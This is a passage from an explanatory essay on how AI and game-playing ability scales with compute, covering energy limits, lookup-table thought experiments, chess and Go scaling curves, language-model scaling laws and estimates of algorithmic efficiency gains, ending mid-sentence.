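Any energy figure depends on what it includes. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) puts the power of the human brain at about 20 watts, so ten hours of thought take about 0.2 kilowatt-hours, not counting the rest of the body or the years of schooling. The paper also shows that learning can seem to need almost no energy if the count leaves something out. A machine supplied with blank memory can in principle copy information into it while releasing almost no heat, but making that memory blank takes work, and counting that work restores the minimum energy for learning.

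Keeping memory intact can use energy too, so Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, measures a computation by its space-time volume, which is the space it occupies multiplied by how long it occupies it. If every operation and every stored cell uses energy at the same constant rate, the total energy is proportional to this volume. Under that assumption, a method that avoids calculation by keeping a huge store of answers uses energy to maintain the store.

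### Elapsed time

Two jobs with the same number of operations can take very different lengths of time. A hundred independent attempts can run at once and finish as quickly as one. Other work must run in order because each step needs the previous step's result. If a tenth of a job must run in order, no number of extra machines can make the whole job more than ten times faster.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, shows how much large-scale parallel work can do. The company began on 1 September 2026 and a week later announced a proof that the three-dimensional equations can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), roughly 10,000 agents worked on the problem at a cost of "millions of dollars". In a week, that many agents could do at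 most about 190 agent-years of work. A single agent might have needed less time, because many of the 10,000 may have explored dead ends or repeated one another's work. Some parallel work also goes into checking. According to Scientific American, a prompt that OpenAI released with another proof told the model to divide the work among up to 64 agents, which helps to catch false proofs.

The definition of a level of intelligence can include a time limit. Under Genewein and colleagues' definition, a superintelligence must outperform a large group of experts in at most perhaps a tenth of the time, so a machine that took a thousand years to find the same answers would not qualify.

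### A machine that looks everything up

An old thought experiment shows why we have to count every resource a machine uses. In the Turing Test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. A machine that stored every possible conversation up to some length, each with a sensible next reply, could answer by looking up the conversation so far. It would need little computation but an enormous memory. Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, and this machine became the standard example of sensible behaviour without intelligence.

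The memorizing machine does very little calculation, so if we counted only operations, the requirement curve for human conversation would be nearly flat. But the machine needs an enormous amount of memory. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, estimates that speech carries about 17 bits of information a second, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. An hour allows about 10^18,000 of them. Shieber also calculated how long conversations could get before a spherical machine could no longer store all of them. Most of his cases assume one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10^−35 metres across, which is far denser than any real storage.

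| Radius of the machine | Storage density | Longest conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 69 billion light years | One bit per Planck volume | 37.2 seconds |
| 6.9 billion light years | One bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
| About that of the Earth | One bit per Planck volume | 25.2 seconds |
| One mile | One bit per Planck volume | 23.1 seconds |
| One mile | A trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

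Shieber estimated the size of the universe, 6.9 billion light years, from its age. The two largest machines would do worse than the table suggests, because a reply from the far side would take billions of years to arrive. If the signal must arrive before the conversation ends, Shieber's limit is about 27 seconds.

People can talk for hours using a brain with about 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, so working out replies must take vastly less memory than storing a reply for every possible conversation. Aaronson considers whether every program that can pass the Turing test needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the test. He finds no compelling evidence for this, and the brain is a counterexample if it is itself an efficient computer.

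### Finding a design and running it

Someone would also have to fill in the lookup table, working out a sensible reply to every possible conversation before the machine could answer its first question. For any mind, finding the program may take a great deal of compute even if running it takes little.

Özkural puts numbers on this for a search that starts with no knowledge at all. The search runs every possible program side by side and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. The time it takes to find the right program is then, to within a factor of two,

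running time × 2^(length in bits)

A program 100 bits long takes about 10^30 times as long to find as to run. Özkural combines this with the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe has performed at most about 10^120 operations. Even a search using that many operations could not be guaranteed to find a program longer than about 400 bits, or about 50 typed characters.

People routinely write useful programs far longer than that because they build on earlier work and search in steps. If a 400-bit program consists of ten 40-bit parts, and the searcher can tell when each part is right, the search takes about 10 × 2^40, or 10^13, trials instead of 10^120. Evolution also built the brain in small steps, though over billions of years, and every new brain now inherits the result. But a better mind may not be reachable this way. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with suggesting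 that an efficient program for human conversation might exist but take exponential resources to find.

The resources needed to run a design depend on the design itself, so if they exceed the physical budget, nobody can ever run it. The resources needed to find a design depend on what the searcher already knows, so a civilisation that starts with better ideas could find a design that another could not.

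## The shapes the curve can take, shown on board games

Knowing how much compute one level of ability needs isn't enough to work out how much the next level needs. We also need to know the shape of the curve that relates ability to compute. Four simple shapes cover most of the cases people discuss. In the formulas below, C is compute as a multiple of what a system uses today, L is the level the system reaches, and L₀ is its level today. Inverting a formula gives the compute needed for a chosen level. If the formula describes the best possible method, its inverse is the requirement curve.

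### Four formulas

With logarithmic returns, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, a:

L = L₀ + a × log10(C), with the inverse C = 10^((L − L₀)/a)

With a power law, every tenfold increase multiplies the level by the same factor, 10^k:

L = L₀ × C^k, with the inverse C = (L/L₀)^(1/k)

With a ceiling, every tenfold increase removes the same fraction of the distance that remains to a maximum, M:

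L = M − (M − L₀) × C^(−k), with the inverse C = ((M − L₀)/(M − L))^(1/k)

As L approaches M, the compute needed grows without limit, so no spending reaches M itself.

With a threshold, the system jumps to its top level once compute reaches some amount C*, and after that more compute only brings speed:

L = L₀ if C is below C*, and L = M otherwise

Every level above L₀ and up to M needs compute C*, and no amount of compute is enough for a level above M. Past this threshold, the time per task is inversely proportional to C, provided that the machine can split the work into parts that run at the same time.

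Suppose a system scores 50 today and its compute grows by a factor of 10^12. The table uses a = 10, k = 1/4, M = 100 and C* = 1,000. It also gives the result if the compute estimate is ten times too high or too low.

| Shape | Level with 10^12 times the compute | With 10^11 times | With 10^13 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 170 | 160 | 180 |
| Power law | 50,000 | about 28,000 | about 89,000 |
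| Ceiling | 99.95 | 99.91 | 99.97 |
| Threshold | 100 | 100, ten times slower | 100, ten times faster |

The error changes the logarithmic answer by 10 points, a twelfth of the total gain. It changes the power-law answer by a factor of 1.8 and hardly affects the system with a ceiling. With a threshold, the error matters only if the budget is close to C*. A budget of 300 would leave the system at 50, and a budget of 3,000 would take it to 100.

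In this example, mistaking one shape for another matters far more than a tenfold error in the budget. The compute needed to go from 50 to 90 also depends on the shape. It is 10,000 times today's with logarithmic returns, 625 times with the ceiling and about ten times with the power law.

### Chess and Go

Board games show these shapes well because compute and playing strength are both easy to measure. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, during which the programs' computing power grew about 10^8-fold. They measured computing power in positions examined per second and strength in Elo, a rating scale on which a given lead always means the same odds of winning. A straight line fitted to 31 data points rises 242 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing power. The engineers of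 Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, assumed a similar gain of about 200 points when they planned its hardware.

Returns in chess are logarithmic partly because each extra move a program looks ahead multiplies the number of positions it has to examine. If each player had ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead would mean examining 10,000 positions, and looking six moves ahead would mean examining a million. If each extra move of foresight adds about the same number of rating points, strength rises with the logarithm of compute.

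Go has far more possible moves than chess, yet Thompson and colleagues found nearly the same slope, 246 points per tenfold increase in computing power. But computing power accounts for only 49 per cent of the variation in strength among Go programs, compared with 88 per cent in chess. Better methods probably explain part of the difference. Go programs improved sharply in 2006, for example, when they adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising lines of play instead of examining every line.

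The same chess data follow a power law if we measure strength by the odds of winning. A lead of D Elo points means odds of 10^(D/400), so 242 points per tenfold increase makes the odds proportional to

C^(242/400), or about C^0.6

A program with ten times the computing power of an otherwise similar rival would have odds of about four to one, or an 80 per cent chance of winning. If the trend held for another factor of 10^12 in compute, the gain would be about 2,900 Elo points, or odds of 18 million to one of beating today's program. An error of one order of magnitude in the compute would change the Elo gain by 242 points and the odds by a factor of four.

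A third measure, the expected share of points against a fixed opponent, cannot exceed 100 per cent. The future program would score within a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point of that limit against today's program. Programs long ago passed the part of this curve that matters for beating human players. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a cheap smartphone can now defeat a world champion.

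Programs gained both better methods and more computing power between 1957 and 2019, and the slope of 242 combines the two effects. It therefore doesn't describe how any single program improves with more computing power. Thompson and colleagues argue that computing power did cause improvement, since engineers in such fields regularly test what happens when a program gets more of it. Their argument is convincing, but it doesn't show that computing power alone was worth 242 points.

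Tests on single programs give a curve that flattens. Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) reports matches between the chess program Stockfish 8 and a copy of itself with half the thinking time. The results are grouped below into three sixteenfold increases in thinking time.

| Positions examined per move | Elo gained | Elo per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,000 | 899 | about 750 |
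| 68,000 to 1.1 million | 403 | about 335 |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 97 | about 80 |

The individual steps are noisy, but the trend is clear. A newer program behaves similarly. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small neural network for two and a half days on eight graphics chips. It reached about 2,456 Elo with 100 searches per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000, so the three tenfold increases added 469, 189 and 137 points. Each rating is based on 100 games and could be off by about 50 points. Some of the flattening may also come from Braun running more searches in parallel at the two largest budgets, which can make each search less useful.

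Draws probably contribute to the flattening too. In the network's match at 100,000 searches against its closest opponent, 56 of the 100 games were draws, and a draw pulls two ratings together. The flattening also depends on the program. The engine Houdini 3 kept gaining at least 70 points per doubling up to about four million positions a move, while Stockfish 8 fell below that rate at around one million. The curves for single programs flatten while the historical line stays fairly straight, probably because each new generation of programs made better use of the greater computing power available to it.

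### Games with a known maximum

No strategy can beat perfect play, so every game of this kind has a ceiling. Nobody knows how far away the ceiling is in chess, but researchers have reached it in smaller games.

Jones (2021) trained programs to play Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a grid of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The programs learned by playing against themselves, as AlphaZero does, on boards from three to nine cells wide. Their strength rose by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in training compute, then levelled off once they played perfectly. The same compute produced less strength on larger boards, by a predictable amount. Jones could therefore use small-board experiments, which needed less compute, to predict the results of experiments on larger boards.

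Jones also measured how training can replace search, the exploration of possible moves during a game. A program with ten times the training compute needed about 1/15 as much search to play equally well. With a hundred times the training compute, it would need about 1/225 as much, if there was that much search to remove.

The curves for Connect Four and Pentago, in which players try to line up four and five pieces respectively, also rise in a straight line and then level off. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained more than 2,000 programs on the two games. In both, the odds of winning rose with training compute to the power 0.55, which is 220 Elo per tenfold increase. Connect Four has a solver, a program that finds the best move in any position, so they could compare their programs with perfect play. The programs stopped improving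 when they came within ten Elo points of the solver.

The solver itself shows the threshold shape. Once a computer has enough compute and memory to work out the rest of the game, a faster one finds an equally good move sooner.

Nobody has fully explained the large difference between 220 and 500 Elo. Neumann and Gros suggest that it may come from the type of game, or from Jones making the neural networks deeper as well as wider, while they changed only the width of their own networks.

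More compute can make a program worse. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that in Checkers and the African game Oware, strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. In both games the players remove pieces until few are left, so the same endgame positions come up often. Large Oware networks learned these positions better but got worse at the opening, where good judgement matters more. Oware programs with different training settings became stronger, so the game itself did not set this limit. On the requirement curve, strength never falls as compute grows.

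In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) extended the straight line to single-player games. They trained programs on Starpilot, a space shooting game, and Craftax, a survival game. To calculate Elo ratings, they gave every program the same levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. For each tenfold increase in compute, Elo rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. The fitted line predicted Elo well at up to a hundred times the compute used to fit it, whereas the average game score did not extrapolate reliably. They also set a record in Craftax with a training run of 10^19 FLOP. But they doubt that every game has such a law, because in part of the Craftax data the best network size fell as compute rose.

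The table puts these slopes side by side. The last column assumes that the line holds over the whole tenfold difference.

| Game | Elo per tenfold compute | Power of compute in the odds | Chance of beating a rival with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 | 0.6 | 80% |
| Go | 246 | 0.6 | 80% |
| Hex | 500 | 1.25 | 95% |
| Connect Four | 220 | 0.55 | 78% |
| Pentago | 220 | 0.55 | 78% |
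| Starpilot | 241 | 0.6 | 80% |
| Craftax | 224 | 0.56 | 78% |

Six of the seven slopes are close together, but this may be a coincidence, because the chess and Go figures compare the computing power of different programs over decades, while the others compare training compute within one study.

### Keeping the best of many attempts

One simple process can produce several of these shapes. Suppose a system makes n independent attempts at a problem, scores each one and keeps the best. The value of the best attempt depends on how often unusually good attempts occur.

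If scores follow a bell curve, the best of n attempts scores about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average, where ln is the natural logarithm. With an exponential tail, each extra point makes a score rarer by the same factor, and the best score grows as ln n. With a heavy tail, scores many times higher than usual still turn up fairly often. If doubling a score makes it four times rarer, the best score grows as √n, and other heavy tails give other powers of n. If there is a maximum score, the best score approaches it as n grows. *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025), an economics paper, includes a proof of all four results.

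| Attempts | Bell curve, √(2 ln n) | Exponential tail, ln n | Heavy tail, √n | Scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 3.7 | 6.9 | 32 | 0.999 |
| 10^6 | 5.3 | 13.8 | 1,000 | 0.999999 |
| 10^12 | 7.4 | 27.6 | 1,000,000 | 0.999999999999 |

The bell-curve formula slightly overestimates these values. A more exact formula in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives 3.1, 4.8 and 7.0.

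Men's heights roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about seven centimetres, so the tallest of a thousand men would be about 22 centimetres above average, and the tallest of a trillion only about 49. Wealth has a heavy tail, so the richest person in a large country can be thousands of times richer than the richest person in a village.

With an exponential tail, the best result grows logarithmically with the number of attempts. With a heavy tail it grows as a power law, and with bounded scores it levels off at a ceiling. With a bell curve it grows more slowly than a logarithm but never stops growing. Going from the trillion attempts in the last row to ten trillion raises the bell-curve result by 0.3 and the exponential result by 2.3, and multiplies the heavy-tailed result by 3.2.

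The curve has something like a threshold if each attempt either succeeds or fails. If one attempt in a million succeeds, the chance of at least one success rises from 10 per cent with 100,000 attempts to near certainty with ten million. After that, more attempts per second only bring the first success sooner.

All these differences disappear on the Elo scale. Liu, Mang and colleagues prove in *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) that the best of n attempts beats the best of m by 400 × log10(n/m) Elo points, whatever the distribution of scores, as long as there are no ties. Ten times as many attempts therefore always add 400 points. The formula holds because each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best overall, so the best one comes from the group of n with probability n/(n + m), which is odds of n to m.

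Jones had used the same idea to explain the results in Hex. If each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins, a player with twice as much compute as its opponent wins two thirds of the time. That is close to what Jones observed, although the measured slope of 500 implies about 70 per cent.

A steady gain in Elo therefore doesn't measure how much better the results are. Liu and colleagues give the example of packing 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Raising the sum from 1 to 2 is trivial, but raising it from 2.634 to 2.635 set a new record. Someone who cares about the sum has little left to gain, even if better packings continue to win every comparison.

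### Moving along a curve and shifting it

A system can reach a higher level by using more compute with the same method, which moves it along its capability curve. It can also use a better method, which shifts the whole capability curve but leaves the requirement curve unchanged. If a new method gets the same results with 1/g of the compute, L = f(C) becomes L = f(g × C). In the numerical example at the start, a thousandfold gain in efficiency adds 30 points to the level on the logarithmic curve and multiplies the power-law level by 5.6. It brings the third system closer to its ceiling without raising the ceiling, and it lowers the threshold from 1,000 times today's compute to today's amount.

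The chess computer Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second on specialised chips. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) used a general measure of processor performance to estimate that Stockfish 8 would have matched Kasparov on a 486 personal computer from 1994. A year later, Hippke used the program's measured speeds on old processors instead and moved the date to 1997, which he considered closer to reality. Ordinary chess programs on personal computers reached Kasparov's level only around 2006, so better methods were worth about ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude of compute.

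Such a shift can vary in size along the curve. Hippke found that the advantage shrinks on very slow computers, which can do little with any method. His figures also rely on computer and human ratings matching, which they do only roughly. Better methods also shift the curve for AI models every year.

Curves can also shift for the worse when the task gets harder. Thompson and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in computing power raised the success rate of BP's exploratory offshore drilling by 43 percentage points. But the success rate for a fixed amount of computing power fell by 14 percentage points a year, because companies drill the easy sites first. BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, and much of that growth compensated for harder sites.

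### Weather and proteins

Thompson and colleagues report that the computing power of the US weather agency NOAA grew almost a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017, close to the increase that the four shapes were tested on. Between 1972 and 2017, the average error of the agency's three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 to 3.0 degrees Fahrenheit. Traditional forecasts divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how each affects its neighbours. Halving the width, length and height of the boxes takes eight times as much computation, so accuracy improves slowly as compute grows.

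A straight line through the data gives 0.33 degrees less error for each tenfold increase and accounts for 94 per cent of the variation. If it continued, nine more tenfold increases would remove the error and twelve would make it negative, which is impossible. A power law fits almost as well, at 92 per cent. It gives about 8 per cent less error for each tenfold increase, so twelve more would leave about 1.1 degrees. The two curves agree closely over the measured range but differ greatly outside it, and neither includes the limit that chaos in the atmosphere sets on any forecast.

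Models that learn from past weather have since shifted this curve. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, released in 2023, trained on about four decades of weather data. It produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single machine, and on most measures its forecasts were more accurate than those of the leading traditional system, which needs a supercomputer. On NOAA's old line, using a thousand times less compute would have added about one degree to the error. But the new curve includes only the compute used to make a forecast. Training GraphCast also took compute, as did running the traditional weather models that produced part of its training data.

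The protein figures mix the two kinds of progress in a single slope. A protein is a chain of small units that folds into a particular shape, and a chain of moderate size might have 10^300 possible shapes, far too many to try one by one. Biologists grade predictions from 0 to 100 by how well they match the real structure. Thompson and colleagues found that scores rose by 6.7 points with each tenfold increase in compute, but they could find compute figures for only five models, including DeepMind's learned models AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2. The models also differ in method, so the slope doesn't show how much any one of them would gain from more compute. The slope can't continue for long either, because AlphaFold 2 scored about 92 and would pass 100 after little more than one further tenfold increase.

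## Training compute and the ability of AI models

The chess, weather and protein records reflect both better methods and more compute. The effect of compute is easier to isolate in language models, because researchers can train a series of them with one method and vary only the size. They usually start by measuring the loss, a model's prediction error, which falls in a very regular way as compute rises.

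### Scaling laws

In 2020 a team at OpenAI that included Kaplan found that loss falls along a power law as models grow. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the law and fitted this formula:

loss = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the number of tokens in its training text, and the other letters are constants estimated from experiments. E is the error that remains however much compute is used. The other two terms make up the reducible error. One is large when the model is small, and the other when the model has seen little text.

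Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the compute C is roughly 6 × N × D. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. The best choice keeps the two error terms in a fixed proportion, and the reducible error then falls as C^(−ab/(a + b)). Hoffmann and colleagues found a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, which gives

reducible error ∝ C^−0.154

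Halving the reducible error therefore takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90, times as much compute. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^−0.154, or about 0.7, so it removes about 30 per cent of what is left. After four such increases, about a quarter of the original reducible error remains. This is the ceiling shape from the previous section, with k = 0.154.

The exponent is less certain than the shape of the curve. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured an exponent of 0.093 on small models, using different text and a different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). At that value, halving the reducible error takes about 1,700 times the compute, and a tenfold increase in compute removes only 19 per cent of the error. The difference between the two exponents matters more the further we extrapolate.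 Forethought thinks compute could grow by 11 orders of magnitude using the sunlight that falls on the Earth. If it did, the larger exponent would leave 2 per cent of today's reducible error and the smaller one 9 per cent.

Even with a perfect forecast of a model's loss, we would not know what the model could do. In Pachocki's account, GPT-2 was arguably the first model to write coherent paragraphs consistently, GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation and GPT-4 could reason productively in writing. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by only about 8 per cent. Pachocki stresses that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

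### From prediction error to test scores

A short calculation, which Fogelson and colleagues set out, links loss to test scores. As with the task of many steps earlier, suppose that errors are independent and that one wrong token ruins an answer T tokens long. Loss is a negative logarithm, so if the floor is negligible for these tokens and the reducible error is L, the model gets each one right with probability e^−L. The chance of getting all of them right is

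score = (e^−L)^T = e^(−L × T)

Let C be compute as a multiple of what some reference model used, and L₁ the reducible error of that model. The scaling law says that L = L₁ × C^−k, so

score = e^(−T × L₁ × C^−k)

This formula gives an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of C. The table shows its values for k = 0.154 and a test on which the reference model makes one error per answer on average (L₁ × T = 1).

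| Compute, relative to the reference model | Average errors per answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 4.1 | 2% |
| 1/100 | 2.0 | 13% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 100 | 0.49 | 61% |
| 10,000 | 0.24 | 78% |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 89% |
| 100 million | 0.06 | 94% |

Each row has a hundred times the compute of the one above, and each step cuts the reducible error by the same proportion. The middle steps add 24 points each to the score, but the last adds between five and six. Once the score is high, the share of wrong answers is close to L × T, so halving it requires halving the reducible error, which takes 90 times the compute. Going from 10 per cent wrong to 1.25 per cent would take three halvings, or about 730,000 times the compute.

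Fogelson and colleagues cite two studies that found that S-shaped curves fit real benchmark scores. The derivation explains the shape of the curve better than the exact numbers, because most questions allow more than one wording of the right answer, a model can correct itself partway through, and a real test mixes easy and hard questions.

The formula also predicts that longer tasks need far more compute. Keeping the same score on an answer ten times as long requires a tenth of the error per token, which takes 10^(1/0.154), or about three million, times the compute. Measurements of what models can do suggest that the actual increase is much smaller.

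### Ability on broader scales

Ho and colleagues studied how the capability index that they built from many benchmarks depends on training compute. They assumed logarithmic returns:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

b stands for the quality of the method, and k for the gain from compute alone. Measuring k requires models that share a method but differ in size. Three families had enough data: Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. Their values of k were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, with an average of 0.168.

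At that average, ten times the compute adds 0.39 to the capability score. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this version of the scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so closing the gap with compute alone would take about 500 times GPT-4's training compute. The multiple is 190 for the steepest of the three families and about 6,300 for the flattest. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which scores only 2.09, so OpenAI did not close the gap with compute alone.

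Time horizons rise with compute along a power law. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They measured the horizons of the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred those of the Qwen models from benchmark scores. Their 30 data points cover about four orders of magnitude of compute. A single slope for both families explains 91 per cent of the variation within each group of points:

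time horizon ∝ (training compute)^0.454

Ten times the compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the compute. Going from one hour to 160 hours, roughly a working month, would take about 70,000 times the compute if the trend held and methods stayed the same.

By this measurement, a task ten times as long requires about 160 times the compute, whereas the token-by-token formula predicts three million times. The gap may arise partly because the formula uses one average error for every token, when only some tokens decide whether a task succeeds, and partly because models correct their own mistakes. The length of the tasks that a model completes can rise fairly quickly even when its loss falls slowly.

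Neither study gives much evidence about models far larger than those it examined. Ho and colleagues estimated their slope from 12 models. Whitfill and colleagues don't regard their evidence as decisive, and the points in their graph level off at the top.

### The need for data

One likely cause of that levelling off is that Meta trained all the Llama 3.1 models on the same text. In Hoffmann's formula, enlarging the model without adding text shrinks only the term A / N^a, so the loss can never fall below E + B / D^b, however much compute the training uses.

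Scores on Epoch AI's current index look consistent with this. The Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters score 115, 125 and 128. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters took about nine times as much compute and added ten points, while going from 70 to 405 billion took about six times as much and added three. The uncertainty ranges of all three scores overlap, so this is only an illustration. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for the effect by replacing each model's compute with the least that would have reached the same loss with model size and text in balance. A straight line then explained 95 per cent of the variation. A slightly bending curve explained 97 per cent, so some flattening remains.

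To keep compute and text in balance, ten times the compute needs about three times the text, and a million times the compute needs about a thousand times the text. Compute can grow by those factors for much longer than the stock of human writing can. A developer who runs short of text can choose better text, but the gains vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues describe a comparison in which the compute needed for training differed by no more than a factor of three among most older web collections, while one new collection's creators claimed a tenfold saving. They also cite work by Sorscher and colleagues, who found that error can fall exponentially with the amount of data, instead of as a power law, if the method of choosing which examples to keep is good enough. Nobody knows whether such selection would work at the scale of the largest models.

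Models can also produce their own training data. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past a shortage of good text fairly smoothly by using a form of reinforcement learning, in which models train on what they do in simulations and in the real world.

### Reinforcement learning

According to IT之家, Kaplan also cited three Claude models as evidence that reinforcement learning can raise ability without changing the loss. Their pretraining loss was almost identical, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 on Anthropic's version of the index, Claude 3.6 Sonnet 133 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 140.

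Epoch AI found a similar difference between kinds of model. Since late 2024, the best index score has risen by 14 points a year, but by only six for models that do not reason at length. The extra eight points have two causes, because developers train reasoning models largely with reinforcement learning and those models also use more compute on each question. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change from conventional to reasoning models improved ability about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but reasoning models cost much more to run.

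These figures show how much ability developers gained but not how much compute the reinforcement learning took, so they do not give a slope of ability against compute. Experiments on board games and video games do give one, because researchers recorded both. In the experiments described in the previous section, the odds of winning rose roughly as a power of training compute until play approached perfection. But games have fixed rules and automatic scores, which many of the things people want from a language model lack.

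### How much compute better methods save

The compute that better methods save each year is hard to measure, because better methods and larger budgets usually arrive in the same models.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others, is the best-known early estimate of how quickly better methods reduce the compute that language models need. They collected results for hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a statistical model of how loss depended on compute, data and the year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year, and fell about 22,000-fold over roughly a decade. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for the link between large budgets and good methods could reduce the 22,000-fold figure by about a factor of ten.

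Ho and colleagues used their index instead of loss. With k fixed at 0.168, they calculated b, the quality of the method, for every model whose training compute they knew. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing by k converts this into a compute saving of e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold a year. This estimate depends heavily on k, because a smaller k attributes less of the progress to compute and more to methods. The LLaMA 2 slope gives a fourfold saving and the LLaMA 3.1 slope gives a twentyfold one. With the uncertainty in the trend included, the range is from no saving to fiftyfold a year.

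Unlike loss, the index also reflects training done after pretraining, which may partly explain why the figure is double the earlier one.

Whitfill and colleagues divided the growth of time horizons by 0.454 to get the growth of effective compute, then subtracted the growth of physical compute. From the remainder, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given time horizon falls 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2 to 37.

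Prices give a separate check, because a method that needs less compute should also cost less to use. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined the prices of AI models from April 2024 to November 2025 with their scores on three benchmarks, which covered graduate-level science questions, contest mathematics and software repair. The samples ranged from 21 prices for 19 models to 138 prices for 93 models. Among the models that offered the best value at the time, the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year.

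Competition and cheaper chips account for part of that fall in price. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at open-weight models, which sellers cannot mark up by much because anyone can run them. They then divided by the yearly improvement in hardware. This left about a threefold saving, which they attribute to better methods.

The price of reaching a given score on the science questions fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Meanwhile, the cost of running the newest and best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because they were larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the progress on the science questions coincided with higher spending per question.

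*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates, giving the most weight to the one based on prices, and gets a 2.5-fold saving a year. The table compares the figures.

| Level held fixed | Compute counted | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Training | 2.8-fold |
| Time horizon | Training | 3.5-fold (2 to 37) |
| Capability index | Training | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
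| Benchmark score, from prices | Test-time | about 3-fold |
| Four estimates pooled | Both | 2.5-fold (1.5 to 7.5) |

Most central estimates of the yearly saving in compute are close to threefold, but the evidence may be weaker than that agreement suggests. Tadepalli notes that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude. Over ten years, a 2.5-fold yearly saving compounds to about 10,000-fold, and a sixfold saving to about 60 million-fold.

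The share of progress that comes from methods is less disputed. In Ho and colleagues' data, the leading models gained 0.55 units a year, and methods contributed 0.297 of that, a little over half. Tadepalli uses an estimate that methods account for 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons, with a range of 31 to 71 per cent.

### Savings that grow with scale

All these estimates assume that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. A method that reduces it a thousandfold at 10^22 FLOP would then do the same at 10^16 and 10^30 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by training models.

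Researchers replaced the components of a small modern language model with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Combining several of them saved less than the product of their separate savings, because their effects partly overlapped. Compared with an older kind of network, the whole set reduced compute by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7. Even with generous allowances for improvements the researchers could not test, such as better text, the total was about 76, compared with a historical estimate of 22,000.

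Much of the rest seems to come from a single design change. Before 2017 the leading language models were LSTMs, networks that read a text one token at a time and carry a summary forward. The Transformer, which replaced them and is the basis of today's models, can look back at every earlier token directly. In the experiments, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels gives an early Transformer an advantage of about 350-fold.

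The saving grows because the Transformer has a larger exponent in its scaling law. Suppose two methods have the same reducible error at 10^20 FLOP, and that the error falls as C^−0.12 with the old method and as C^−0.15 with the new one. The old method then needs

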